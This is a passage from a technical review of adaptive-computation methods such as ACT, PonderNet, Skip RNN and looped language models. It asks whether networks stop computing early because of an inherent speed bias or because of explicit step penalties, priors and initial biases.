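The Wikipedia networks predicted text one byte at a time. ACT hardly changed their error, and they took far fewer steps than the networks on the other tasks. They took more steps at spaces, commas and full stops, where a new word or clause was about to begin, but not on strings of digits such as ID numbers, which were unpredictable however many steps they took. The gradient can explain this more simply than the idea that the network chooses to save effort. Where extra steps don't affect the prediction loss, the only term left is the penalty on steps, which favours taking fewer.

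Larger charges can nearly eliminate extra steps. Zhang and Klabjan (2018), in *Layer Flexible Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a variant of ACT on the same kind of text with τ at 0.06 and a cap of three steps. Only 0.24% of the validation sequences ever used more than one step. Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, used much smaller charges, from 0.001 down to 0.00005, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their best model, with a charge of 0.001, took five steps on average. When they limited it to a set number of steps, its accuracy was similar anywhere from 4 to 20, so its average was near the low end of the range that worked about equally well. Either a native speed prior or the charge would have that effect.

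### Whether an uncharged network would ponder "for as long as possible"

Zhang and Klabjan repeat Graves's prediction, but they didn't run ACT without a penalty on steps either. ACT must answer by step M, so taking more steps lowers the loss only if it improves the answer.

Graves's experiments with the smallest time penalties come close to testing whether networks prolong computation for its own sake. With τ at 0.0001, running 100 steps instead of 10 adds only 0.009 to the objective for an item, while guessing on a yes-or-no question adds 0.69. If networks had any appreciable tendency to take unnecessary steps, they should have run close to the cap, but Graves reports that they settled far below it in every experiment.

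Some of these networks took very many steps early in training, although the starting bias was meant to prevent this, so Graves lowered the cap for addition to 20. Their step counts therefore rose from about two to a high value and later fell, with a charge on every step throughout. The rise shows that ACT networks can learn to take more steps even when they start with few. The later fall could come from the charge, the instability of long computations or a native speed prior, and these experiments can't separate the three.

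### Runs with no charge at all

When Banino and colleagues reran ACT on parity for comparison with PonderNet, they tried τ = 0 and 19 values between 0.0002 and 0.02, with ten random seeds each and a cap of 20 steps. ACT solved the task at only a few of these values, and even then the results varied greatly between seeds. Graves reported much better results for the same range of charges. The rerun confirms that ACT is unstable, but the paper does not discuss the runs at zero separately or report how many steps they took, so it does not show how long a network computes without a charge.

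Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, do give step counts. They first trained MAC, a recurrent network that answers questions about pictures, without a halting unit. They then added ACT, with one of six charges per step or none, and trained for another 30 passes through the data. The main test was CLEVR, a set of questions about images of simple solid shapes, on which MAC normally runs 12 steps.

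The version without a charge took 3.2 steps on average, which makes it the clearest counterexample to the prediction that uncharged networks compute for as long as possible. Its early stopping goes beyond what a native speed prior would do, because it reduced accuracy. The network answered 95.8% of the questions correctly, compared with up to 98.6% for MAC with a fixed number of steps. The number of steps also hardly changed when the researchers varied the charge.

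A halting unit that had learned little would behave similarly. Eyzaguirre and Soto normally gave their halting units no starting bias, so the first outputs would be close to 0.5 and the network would begin by stopping after two or three steps. Training had few ways to raise this to twelve, which worked better, because ACT's gradient does not include steps that have not run. Eyzaguirre and Soto themselves blame the noisy gradients caused by ACT's jumps. Even the ACT model they picked for its accuracy and high step count averaged between three and five steps on every type of question, from the easiest to the hardest.

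They ran the same comparison on GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, on which MAC is about equally accurate with two, three or four steps. ACT averaged 2.15 steps without a charge, and 2.31, 2.26 and 1.99 with charges of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. This resembles the test that could reveal a native speed prior, because further steps neither helped nor hurt. But the starting point was again about two steps, so the average had almost no room to fall.

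Their own method, DACT, runs every step during training and gives every step's share a gradient. With a charge of 0.05, it averaged 1.63 of a possible four steps on GQA. Reducing the charge to 0.001 raised the average to 3.69 but improved accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The network may have used so many steps partly because the researchers had first trained it to answer after exactly four, which would have left its earlier answers poor. Even so, the smaller charge and any speed prior together did not bring the average down to two steps.

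The most direct evidence comes from *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, in which Sapunov (2026) trained a small looped transformer on very hard Sudoku puzzles. ACT set the number of steps for each cell, up to 18, and most runs had no charge for steps. The network also had memory tokens, extra positions it could use as scratch space. The score was the share of puzzles it filled in without a mistake.

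Sapunov started the halting unit with a bias of either 0 or −3. In the 13 runs with a bias of 0, the network initially stopped after two steps. All of these runs rose to between five and seven steps within the first 3,000 updates, but only four came to solve more than 20% of the puzzles, and the others stayed below 8%. With a bias of −3, the first halting outputs were about 0.05, and the network started at the cap of 18 steps. All nine runs with this bias and 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles, using between 15.5 and 18 steps.

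In the successful runs, the number of steps stayed near the maximum, as Graves had predicted. Sapunov repeated the runs with 16 memory tokens and gradually introduced a charge of 0.001 over the first 20,000 updates. The average number of steps fell from 17.1 to 11.4, while the share of solved puzzles barely changed, from 56.9% to 57.0%. Shorter solutions of the same quality were therefore possible, but gradient descent had not found them without the charge. In the runs without a charge, the number of steps depended more on the random seed than on any tendency to save steps. Two such runs with 32 memory tokens both solved 57.4% of the puzzles, one with 15.5 steps and the other with all 18.

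Some runs without a step penalty did become shorter. Without memory tokens, the network solved almost no puzzles, and when it started at 18 steps, it ended at about eight. A speed prior could explain that fall, but not why runs that began at two steps rose to between five and seven while also solving almost nothing. Averaging a few poor answers probably gives a lower loss than using a single one, and later steps probably make the average worse. Measuring the loss after each step would test this. Sapunov credits averaging with making ACT more reliable than a fixed 18 steps, which gave scores between 45% and 63% depending on the seed.

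The timing of the charge also mattered. In a single run, Sapunov applied the charge of 0.001 from the first update, and the network fell from the cap to 3.7 steps and failed to learn the task, solving 3.8% of the puzzles. When introduced gradually, the same charge removed a third of the steps without reducing accuracy. If gradient descent has a speed prior of its own, its effect in these runs was much weaker than the effect of this small charge.

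## Charging for steps in Universal Transformers, image networks and networks that skip

Sapunov's Sudoku network, which stayed near its cap of 18 steps until training penalized it for using them, is a small Universal Transformer. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues introduced this design in *Universal Transformers* (2018). It is a looped transformer that runs ACT separately at each position in the text, so an ambiguous word can get more steps than a plain one. They write that a position that halts keeps its state while the others continue. However, the code in their appendix runs the block on every position until the last one halts, so stopping early at one word saves no computation by itself.

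On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, the number of steps rose with the number of facts needed for the answer, averaging 2.3 for one supporting fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. In the three-fact stories, which are longer and contain more irrelevant sentences, many positions halted after one or two steps and only a few ran for longer. Halting also slightly improved accuracy. When one network learned all 20 tasks from the larger training set, the average error was 0.29% with halting and 0.47% without.

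On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the adaptive network averaged 8.2 steps and reached a perplexity of 142 (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). Networks with a fixed number of steps did worse, reaching 319 with six steps, 202 with eight and 239 with nine. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, because it encourages fewer steps for some words.

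That reading is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the adaptive network also blends the states from several steps. The fixed networks don't do this, and blending alone can improve predictions. The adaptive network's advantage was also much smaller in accuracy than in perplexity. It predicted the right word 19% of the time, against 18% for the fixed eight-step network. On translation, halting made the results slightly worse.

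Dehghani and colleagues report neither the size of their ponder cost nor a run without one, so we can't tell from their step counts how much of the effect comes from the ponder cost and how much from a speed prior. Sapunov's runs without a ponder cost are the nearest substitute, and they show that per-position halting was still in use in 2026. Other descendants of the Universal Transformer kept only its loop. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) notes that ALBERT, a language model that reuses its layers, dropped the halting. Today's looped language models usually have a different kind of exit gate.

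### Image networks that stop region by region

Figurnov, Collins and colleagues (2016) applied ACT to image classifiers in *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks*. They used ResNet-101, which has 33 residual units in four blocks. Each unit has its own weights, unlike the steps of a looped network. In one version, the whole image stops at the same unit within each block. In the spatial version, each region stops separately, and its features then stay fixed while the network keeps processing its neighbours.

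For each charge, the table gives the number of units run and the accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary network with about the same number of units.

| Halting | Charge per unit | Units run, of 33 | Accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.01 | 11.9 | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Whole image | 0.005 | 15.9 | 74.0% | 74.3% |
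| Whole image | 0.001 | 23.7 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| Whole image | 0.0005 | 27.9 | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| By region | 0.01 | 11.7 | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| By region | 0.005 | 21.9 | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| By region | 0.001 | 29.4 | 75.8% | 76.1% |

Depth rose steadily as the charge fell, with no sign of levelling off before the full 33 units, where accuracy is 76.0%. Almost all the change happened in the third block, which has 23 units. Nobody ran the network with a charge of zero, but nothing in the trend suggests that it would have stayed shallow. At this image size, halting helped little, since an ordinary network cut to the same depth did about as well or better. Halting by region helped more on larger images, where a charge of 0.005 gave 78.4% accuracy, against 77.6% for the ordinary network that used a similar amount of computation.

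Figurnov and colleagues had to work around "dead" residual units. The last units in a block got little training signal and so contributed little, and the computation saved by skipping them outweighed any early gain in accuracy. These units could recover, but only very slowly. A deep unit may therefore go unused because it was undertrained, whether or not gradient descent tends toward faster solutions. The team believed that recurrent networks avoid this problem because all their steps share weights. But sharing weights doesn't fully prevent it, since the second loop in one of Marchenko and colleagues' Qwen conversions was barely readable.

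To remedy this, they copied the weights of a trained ResNet-101 and set the halting bias to −3, so that a block would run about 21 units before stopping. Since the other three blocks have only three or four units each, the network began training using roughly 31 of its 33 units. With the smallest penalty on computation, it ended at 27.9, only about three fewer.

### The charge rewritten as a prior

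Figurnov and colleagues built their 2017 method, probabilistic ACT, on the link between ACT's charge and a geometric prior. The prior on the number of units z is proportional to e^(−τz). Training looks for the depth that best combines accuracy with prior probability. Because the negative logarithm of the prior is τz plus a constant, the objective becomes

expected loss + τ × expected number of units,

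which is the expected loss from earlier with an ordinary ponder cost. Calling the charge a prior changes its justification but not its gradient. The objective also lacks the reward for spread that a KL term contains, so its optimum puts all the probability on a single depth.

A network that stops at random is harder to train. The team compared two ways of estimating the gradient on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, in a network with 1,344 stopping decisions. REINFORCE, which tries random decisions and makes those that turn out well more likely, gave gradients with about a hundred times the variance of a method that temporarily replaces each yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1. With the smoother method, probabilistic ACT matched the spatial version's trade-off between accuracy and computation. It needed a somewhat lower τ for the same saving, perhaps because its penalty covers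 the whole expected depth, whereas ACT's gradient depends only on the remainder.

These networks also started from trained weights and a bias of −3, and every reported run had a positive τ. The technique has stayed in use more than the image networks have. For example, Wu and colleagues' 2026 language models use a geometric prior of this kind.

### More steps for harder mazes

In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023), Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues trained recurrent image networks with ACT on two puzzles. In PathFinder the network must tell whether two dots lie on the same curve, and in Mazes it must mark the route from start to finish. The objective subtracts τ times the sum of all halting outputs before the last, h_1 + … + h_(N−1). This sum equals 1 − R, so the subtracted term has the same gradient as Graves's charge.

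Networks trained on curves of 9, 14 and 18 segments typically stopped after four to six steps on the shortest curves. On curves of 21 and 24 segments, longer than any in training, the best design usually took nine steps and was right 93% and 86% of the time, respectively. The number of steps also rose with the length of the route in mazes. That design solved 87% of mazes on a 19 × 19 grid and 50% on a 25 × 25 grid, although it was trained on grids no larger than 15 × 15.

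A halting unit with negligible weights would have stopped at the same point every time, so these units had clearly learned something about when an answer was ready. But the results don't show whether the ponder cost made them stop there. The networks could take up to 12 steps in training and used fewer, which either a ponder cost or a native speed prior would explain, and Veerabadran and colleagues report no run without the ponder cost. Sapunov's 2026 Sudoku experiments include such runs, so they are a better guide for puzzles of this sort.

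### Skip RNN with the charge set to zero

Campos, Jou and colleagues (2017), in *Skip RNN*, reported a full set of runs with no penalty for computation. Their networks read a sequence one item at a time and learn which items to ignore. When a network skips an item, it copies its previous state forward unchanged, so the number of updates over the sequence varies, not the number of steps on each item.

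After each update, a small trained unit outputs a number d between 0 and 1. The network adds d to a running total at each item that follows and updates again once the total reaches 0.5. If d is 0.2, the total goes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, so the network skips two items and updates on the third. If d is 0.5 or more, it skips nothing.

Rounding to a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so Campos and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the answer but ignores the rounding when computing gradients. Leaving aside effects on later decisions, the gradient on the decision to update is then

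g · (new state − old state) + λ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the state and λ is the charge per update. With λ at zero, the only force left is the estimated effect of the update on the loss. An update that makes no difference to the answer gets no push in either direction.

The table shows the percentage of items used by two standard recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU, with and without a very small charge.

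| Task | Items | LSTM, no charge | LSTM, charge 0.00001 | GRU, no charge | GRU, charge 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two marked numbers | 50 | 81% | 54% | 98% | 51% |
| Classify a wave by frequency | 100 | 56% | 47% | 74% | 52% |
| Same wave, sampled twice as often | 200 | 74% | 25% | 84% | 27% |
| Judge a film review | 200 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge a longer film review | 400 | 92% | 95% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
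| Name the action in a video (UCF-101) | 250 | 56% | 10% | 50% | 12% |

On Charades, a video dataset where the network labels the actions in every frame, the LSTM trained without a penalty on steps skipped no frames, and the GRU trained the same way skipped about 8%.

Networks skipped input, in some cases half of it, even when training didn't penalise computation, which at first sight supports a native speed prior. On the addition task, an LSTM trained without a penalty ignored 19% of items and succeeded, while a GRU that ignored a random 2% failed, so the LSTM must have learned which items it could safely skip.

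The networks' starting point weakens that interpretation considerably. Campos and colleagues set the bias of the skipping unit to 1 to make training less sensitive to the random starting weights. This gave an initial d of about 0.73, so every network began by using every item. Usage that starts at 100% can only fall, so random drift in the skipping unit would look like a learned reduction in computation. With a starting bias of −2, d would be about 0.12 and the network would begin by using one item in five. If such networks came to use more items on the same tasks, drift or the loss would explain the results better than a speed prior. The published experiments don't include that comparison.

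Skipping can also lower the loss directly, because each update risks disturbing what the network has stored, and the training signal fades as it passes back through many updates. On UCF-101, accuracy was 67% for the ordinary LSTM and 75% for the skipping version trained without a penalty for updates, so the gain in accuracy could explain the skipping without any preference for speed. The GRU is a better candidate for a speed prior, since it skipped half the frames while its accuracy barely changed, from 79.1% to 79.6%.

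The uncharged networks had a strong prior to overcome, and they used many more steps than they needed. On UCF-101, the LSTM used 7.6 frames and was right 79% of the time with a charge of 0.0001, but used 139 frames and did worse without one. In the wave task, doubling the sampling rate adds no information that the network needs, yet it raised the uncharged LSTM's updates from 56 to 148. With a charge of 0.00001, the LSTM made about 50 updates at either rate. Campos and colleagues attribute the uncharged counts to local minima, because many patterns of skipping solve the task and nothing steers training towards a particular one.

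On the addition task, a penalty of 0.00001 per update, or at most 0.0005 for a whole sequence, cut the GRU's usage from 98% to 51%. Any speed prior gradient descent had in that network was therefore much weaker than the penalty, which serves as a rough upper limit.

### Skipping layers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies similar gates to the layers of language models, with modest results. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) describes a gate that lets each token skip a span of middle layers. At small scale, these models had no better trade-off between loss and computation than ordinary models with fewer layers. *What Layers When* (2025) reports that larger models can skip more without losing performance. But it compares gate designs at set savings, such as 15% of computation, so it doesn't show how much a model would skip without a target.

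In *LayerRoute*, Sikdar (2026) added gates to a 24-layer Qwen model with half a billion parameters, using the straight-through estimator and a penalty for open gates. The gate biases started at −1 for layers 8 to 16, making those layers likely to be skipped, and at +1 for the rest. After training, these nine layers were the skippable ones in all ten runs, which Sikdar presents as a reproducible outcome of training. But their gates averaged 0.27 and the others 0.73, almost exactly what the starting biases give on their own. The learning rate was also so low that a bias could have moved by only about 0.3 during training, too little to change its sign.

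The gates did respond to the input. In the run that Sikdar examined, when the bias alone would have skipped a middle layer, the input reversed that outcome in a median of 93% of cases, so those layers usually ran. The speedup was therefore small, about 4%. Sikdar considers both the charge and the biased start necessary, because without them the model would settle into keeping every layer open. A native speed prior would lead to the opposite result, but no published run leaves out either one.

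## PonderNet and its claim that economy comes naturally

Most of the methods described so far explicitly penalise each step. PonderNet, a halting method that Banino and colleagues developed at DeepMind, has an implicit penalty. An appendix to their paper lists "an incentive to not ponder for longer than the prior" among the benefits of the training objective. In the same paper, they write that training does not explicitly minimise the number of steps, and that the pressure to compute efficiently "happens naturally as a form of Occam's razor", the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. PonderNet would be good evidence for something like a native speed prior if that pressure arose without a penalty. A few lines of algebra give the size of the implicit penalty.

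### How PonderNet decides when to stop

PonderNet uses the simplest kind of halting unit, whose output h_n is the probability of stopping at step n if the network has reached that step. Training minimises the expected loss over all the steps the network runs, rather than stopping the network at random. The network runs until the cumulative halting probability exceeds 0.95 or it reaches a cap, which was 20 steps on parity.

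PonderNet averages the losses from each step, whereas ACT averages the outputs, so in PonderNet a very large late output cannot compensate for a poor early one. Its gradient also reflects how the loss from stopping at one step compares with the losses at later steps, but training still leaves out any steps after the cumulative halting probability passes 95%. If an untrained halting unit outputs 0.5 at every step, the cumulative probability passes 95% after five steps, and training provides no information about a sixth.

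At test time, the network halts after step n with probability h_n and gives its current answer, so its average number of steps equals the mean of the halting distribution. This makes its running time easy to predict, but a network with h_1 = 0.1 will give its first answer one time in ten, however poor that answer is.

The objective includes β times the KL divergence between the halting distribution and a geometric prior, π_n = λ_p (1 − λ_p)^(n−1). The designer chooses λ_p, the prior's constant probability of stopping at each step, which sets the prior's mean to 1/λ_p steps. Banino and colleagues include the term because it pulls the network towards that mean, and because it keeps some probability on every step, so that training explores different stopping times.

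### The charge inside the KL term

The KL term is the sum of p_n ln p_n minus the sum of p_n ln π_n. The sum of p_n ln p_n is minus the entropy H(p), which measures how widely the halting distribution spreads. For the other sum, the logarithm of the prior is

ln π_n = ln λ_p + (n − 1) ln(1 − λ_p).

Averaging this over the halting distribution replaces n with its mean, E[n]. The logarithm of 1 − λ_p is negative, so the result is

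KL = −H(p) + (E[n] − 1) × |ln(1 − λ_p)| − ln λ_p.

A cap on the number of steps changes only the constant at the end. PonderNet therefore minimises the expected loss plus a penalty of β |ln(1 − λ_p)| per expected step, minus a bonus of β H(p) for spreading the halting probability across steps. Without the bonus, the objective would have the same form as that of probabilistic ACT. Figurnov and colleagues left the bonus out because they wanted a single best number of steps for each input.

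Banino and colleagues set β to 0.01 on all their tasks. With λ_p = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 × 0.105, or about 0.001 per step. That is well within the range of explicit penalties Graves tried, and within the range Banino and colleagues used for ACT.

The decomposition also bears on the paper's claim that PonderNet is less sensitive to its settings than ACT. Raising λ_p from 0.1 to 0.5 shortens the prior's mean from ten steps to two but raises the per-step penalty less than sevenfold, to 0.007. The ACT runs covered a hundredfold range of penalties, so some of PonderNet's apparent robustness may come from testing a narrower range.

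### Three steps on parity

For the parity task, Banino and colleagues used a small recurrent network with 128 hidden units, which received 64 numbers at once. They tried ten values of λ_p with ten random seeds each, and PonderNet solved the task at every value except 0.9. They also ran 30 seeds at λ_p = 0.1, where the prior's mean is ten steps, and the networks settled at an average of about three steps. They present this as the network overcoming its prior to reach a more efficient thinking time.

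This claim has some merit. The KL term as a whole pulls the halting distribution towards the prior, and its bonus for spread discourages very short computations. Any halting distribution with a mean of three steps has a KL distance of at least about 0.5 from this prior. Stopping sooner therefore slightly increased the networks' KL term, and something other than the charge must have offset the increase.

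A simple example shows how far the penalty alone would shift halting. Suppose the network's answers are guesses at steps 1 and 2 and equally good at every step from 3 to 20. The best halting distribution is then the prior with steps 1 and 2 removed, which has a mean of 8.8 steps. The table compares it with distributions that put all their probability on a single step.

| Halting distribution | Average steps | KL distance | Added to the objective |
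|---|---|---|---|
| The prior restricted to steps 3 to 20 | 8.8 | 0.24 | 0.002 |
| Always step 3 | 3 | 2.38 | 0.024 |
| Always step 10 | 10 | 3.12 | 0.031 |
| Always step 20 | 20 | 4.17 | 0.042 |

If the loss is really flat, the penalty does not explain an average of three steps. But the numbers in the last column are tiny compared with the 0.69-nat loss from guessing, so very small differences in loss could outweigh them.

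If the loss rises by 0.01 nats with each step after the third and β is 0.01, the best halting distribution makes each of those steps less likely by a further factor of e and averages 3.5 steps. A rise of 0.005 per step would give an average of 4.2. On a yes-or-no question, 0.01 nats is the difference between being 99% and 100% sure of the right answer, so accuracy would not reveal it. Later steps could easily become this much worse, because steps that lose halting probability also receive less training. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions and is probably the main one.

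Near-certain halting could also produce short computations. If a network always stops at the same step, it gets no bonus for spread, and only the charge differs between stopping times. The table shows that always stopping at step 3 then adds 0.007 less to the loss than always stopping at step 10. Networks trained this way sometimes do learn a nearly deterministic halting distribution, as Kuo and colleagues found on binary addition, but Banino and colleagues report only average step counts, not the full distributions.

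The paper describes λ_p = 0.1 as starting the network at ten steps, but the prior enters only through the objective and does not set the halting unit's initial output. The paper mentions no special starting bias, and without one a halting unit begins at an average of about two steps. If these networks began that way, training raised their average from two steps to three rather than lowering it from ten, and the small differences in the objective put little pressure on it to rise further.

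The expected loss is also lower when the network has its answer ready early. Before the network has learned anything, every step has a loss of 0.69, so the objective is lowest when the halting distribution matches the prior. With the cap at 20 steps, the prior puts 22% of its probability on the first two steps and 70% on the first nine. Under this distribution, a network that solves parity by step 3 has an expected loss of 0.15, while one that needs until step 10 has an expected loss of 0.48. This difference is about 45 times the penalty for the seven extra steps. It would push gradient descent strongly towards the faster method even if gradient descent had no bias towards speed.

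A native speed prior could still have contributed to the result. Measuring the loss after each step would help separate the explanations. If the loss were flat from step 3 onwards and networks that began at ten steps still came down to three, with their probability spread over several steps, the drop would be hard to explain without a preference for speed.

At λ_p = 0.9, the penalty is only 0.023 per step, so two extra steps would add 0.046 to the loss, far less than solving parity would remove. The failure there more likely comes from the prior, which puts 90% of its probability on the first step. While every answer is still a guess, nothing pushes the halting unit away from the prior, so all the later steps together get a tenth of the training, and the network may never learn to use them. Sapunov's Sudoku network failed in a similar way when steps were penalized from the first update.

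### Longer inputs and other tasks

Banino and colleagues also trained networks on inputs of 96 numbers, of which between 1 and 48 were non-zero, and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right and took about five steps, nearly twice as many as in the first experiment. ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet's halting unit had learned to respond to its input, so the short computations on parity did not come merely from an untrained unit. The unit could still have learned this without moving far from its starting average.

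On bAbI, PonderNet used the same kind of transformer as the Universal Transformer. Both solved all 20 tasks. PonderNet's average error was lower, at 0.15%, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Banino and colleagues report that the Universal Transformer took 10,161 steps to solve the tasks and PonderNet took 1,658, but they do not explain how they counted the steps. Part of the gap may arise because PonderNet halts once for the whole input, while the Universal Transformer halts separately at each word. Both networks also had a ponder cost. Banino and colleagues searched over values of λ_p from 0 to 1 for this task but do not report which ones they selected, so the size of PonderNet's ponder cost is unknown.

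The last task in the PonderNet paper required the network to link two images through a third that had appeared with each of them. PonderNet was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the Universal Transformer and 98.3% for MEMO, a network designed for the task. The paper gives no step counts for this comparison.

### The missing controls

Two changes to the objective would test whether PonderNet learns to limit its computation without a penalty on extra steps. Replacing the geometric prior with a uniform one removes that penalty but still rewards spreading the halting probability across steps. Setting β to zero removes both the penalty and the reward. Banino and colleagues ran neither control, and nobody seems to have published either one for PonderNet on parity since.

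Zhu and colleagues used a uniform prior in the Ouro language models, but extra loops tend to improve those models' answers, so the loss itself favours long computations. Wu and colleagues examined the KL term more closely by training language models on PonderNet's objective with a geometric prior at three strengths (β = 0.01, 0.1 and 1), though not at zero. At the weakest setting, the average number of loops rose above the prior's mean. A tenfold increase in β reduced the average from 5.1 to 4.1 in the model with 370 million parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that "only the KL term pushes depth down", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that training applies Occam's razor by itself.

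Their runs with β at 0.1 allow a more precise check. They measured the loss of the 140-million-parameter model when every token had to stop after the same number of loops. The loss was 1.317 bits per byte after one loop, 1.246 after two, 1.225 after three, 1.219 after four and 1.215 after all eight. The last four loops therefore changed the answers very little, much as in the ideal test of a native speed prior.

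If only the KL term pushed the halting unit to stop early, these losses and the prior would determine the best halting distribution. Its mean would be 4.3 loops if a token is about four bytes long, 4.1 if it is three, and 4.4 if it is five. The model's actual average was 4.3. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation treats all tokens alike, but it leaves little for a native speed prior to explain.

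The same calculation does not match the result for the weakest setting. The later loops were so much better in that setting that the best halting distribution would have put nearly all its probability on the eighth, but the average number of loops had reached only 5.6 after 9,000 updates. The average was still rising between the last two reported measurements, so slow learning could explain the shortfall. Differences between tokens could also explain it, if the model had learned to stop early on some tokens and its early answers for them had improved as a result. A bias toward early stopping is also possible, and a run with β at zero would be a good way to test for it.

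### PonderNet with a stronger prior

Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *PALBERT*, applied PonderNet to ALBERT, the language model that reuses its layers, and trained it on standard language-understanding tasks. They set λ_p to 0.1, as in the parity example, but β to 0.5, so the penalty was about 0.05 per layer, fifty times as large as in that example. They reported that the prior had a "huge impact" on where the network stopped. On RTE, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, lowering λ_p to 0.08 made the model stop mostly at the last of its 12 layers.

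This appears to contradict the robustness that Banino and colleagues reported, but the difference in β explains most of the discrepancy. With β at 0.01, a step becomes e times as likely as another, relative to the prior, if its loss is just 0.01 nats lower. The required difference rises to 0.5 nats when β is 0.5, so the halting distribution stays much closer to the designer's prior.

Balagansky and Gavrilov also found that stopping at random lowers performance. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, PonderNet scored 50.8, compared with 57.0 for ordinary ALBERT. Averaging the answers from all the layers raised PonderNet's score to 55.9, which suggests that random stopping caused most of the gap. The score rose to 57.4 when they used a larger halting unit and replaced random stopping with a rule that stops once the accumulated halting probability passes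 0.5. Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their models with β at 0.1, where random stopping needed 4.3 loops to match the quality that a threshold rule reached with 3.1.

### Occam's razor in Bayesian models of depth

Bayesian statistics offers a better argument for Banino and colleagues' claim than their own experiments do. In Bayesian inference, a simple model can score higher than a complex one without any explicit penalty for complexity. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so each gets only a little. A simpler model concentrates its probability on fewer data sets and scores higher when one of those is observed. PonderNet's objective resembles the standard Bayesian one, with the number of steps as the unknown quantity. If the same effect applied to steps, training would favour short computations without any explicit penalty on their length.

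Nazaret and Blei (2022), in *Variational Inference for Infinitely Deep Neural Networks*, built a network with no upper limit on its depth, which learns a probability distribution over the number of layers to use for a whole data set. It learned to use more layers for harder problems, such as separating two interleaved spirals that wound more tightly. It needed only a couple of layers to tell photographs of deer from cars with 99% accuracy, and more to tell cats from dogs, where it reached 88%. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, it used about as many blocks of layers as the best fixed-depth networks, which had 10 to 20, and was slightly more accurate, at 94.4% compared with 94.0%. Fixed-depth networks with 30 blocks did almost as well as those with 10, so this network stayed fairly shallow where extra depth made little difference.

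But the objective penalizes depth in two ways. The prior on the number of layers is a Poisson distribution with a parameter α, and adding a layer to an n-layer network adds ln(n/α) to the objective. This term is negative for shallow networks, so the prior favours making them deeper, and positive once n exceeds α. A second prior favours small weights. Under Nazaret and Blei's approximation, each layer in use adds half the sum of its squared weights to the objective.

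This penalty on weights is the part that can properly be called Occam's razor, and it does not apply to halting. It penalises a deeper network for having more weights, but a looped network reuses the same weights at every step, so extra steps add no penalty. A Bayesian preference for simple models would therefore favour networks with few or small weights, which could still run for a long time, like the short program that solves parity one bit at a time.

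Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Variational Depth Search in ResNets*, also learned a distribution over depth, but without putting a prior on the weights. To encourage shallow networks, they chose a geometric prior on depth that made each extra layer 0.85 times as likely as the one before. This added a penalty of 0.16 nats per layer for the whole data set. The penalty per example was therefore 0.0008 nats per layer with 200 training points, close to PonderNet's, and less than 0.000003 with the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. PonderNet applies its KL term to every input, so its penalty per example does not shrink as the data set grows.

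With 200 points from a pair of spirals, the network used nine layers out of a possible 50. Networks of fixed depth also did best at about nine layers, so the fit to the data could explain this result without the prior. On three larger sets of images, where the penalty had almost vanished, the probability given to each depth rose with depth and then stayed roughly level up to 50 layers. It levelled off at about 18 layers for MNIST and about 30 for photographs of house numbers.

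A native speed prior should have concentrated the probability near the start of that level stretch. Instead, Antorán and colleagues had to choose a cut-off, the smallest depth whose probability was at least 95% of the highest. Removing the layers beyond that depth made the house-number network about 37% faster without reducing its accuracy. The MNIST network became about 62% faster, but its predictions were worse in some cases. When they allowed the network more layers, its average depth increased. The savings in computation came from the cut-off rule, not from gradient descent. However, these networks had separate weights for each layer and one depth for the whole data set, so they are only a rough guide to looped networks.

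The same team then switched to a uniform prior, which does not penalize depth. In *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato, 2020), the network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned most of the probability to the last three layers. The earlier layers had high error rates when used for prediction, and mainly prepared the input for the later ones.

One of their experiments did produce very shallow networks with no penalty on depth. They trained small networks with up to five hidden layers on tables of data, such as house prices in Boston, and maximised the probability of the data directly, without a separately learned distribution over depth. Every run put all its probability on a single depth, most often zero hidden layers.

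This apparently strong preference for speed made the networks less accurate. They fitted the data considerably better when trained with a separately learned distribution under the same uniform prior. Antorán and colleagues attribute the collapse to the same feedback that affects halting units, in which the depth that fits best at the start receives most of the training. The depth a network settled on varied with its initial weights, and it was large in their example with wine data.

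## Looped language models: collapse to the last loop and to the first

A uniform prior on the number of steps keeps PonderNet's reward for spreading out the halting probability but removes its penalty on later steps. Zhu and colleagues used a uniform prior to train Ouro, a pair of looped language models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They argue that without the reward for spread, the exit gate would put all its probability on the last loop. Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with the same architecture as the smaller Ouro, and its gate stopped after the first loop instead. A native speed prior could also reduce a model to one loop without any penalty on later steps, so the cause of that collapse matters.

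### Ouro's exit gate and objective

Ouro applies one block of layers four times. The block has 24 layers in the smaller model and 48 in the larger. After each loop, the model predicts the next token and the exit gate gives a probability of stopping. The last loop gets the remaining probability. Each token has its own halting distribution, but in training every token goes through all four loops regardless of the gate's output.

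For each token, the objective is

p_1 l_1 + p_2 l_2 + p_3 l_3 + p_4 l_4 − β H(p),

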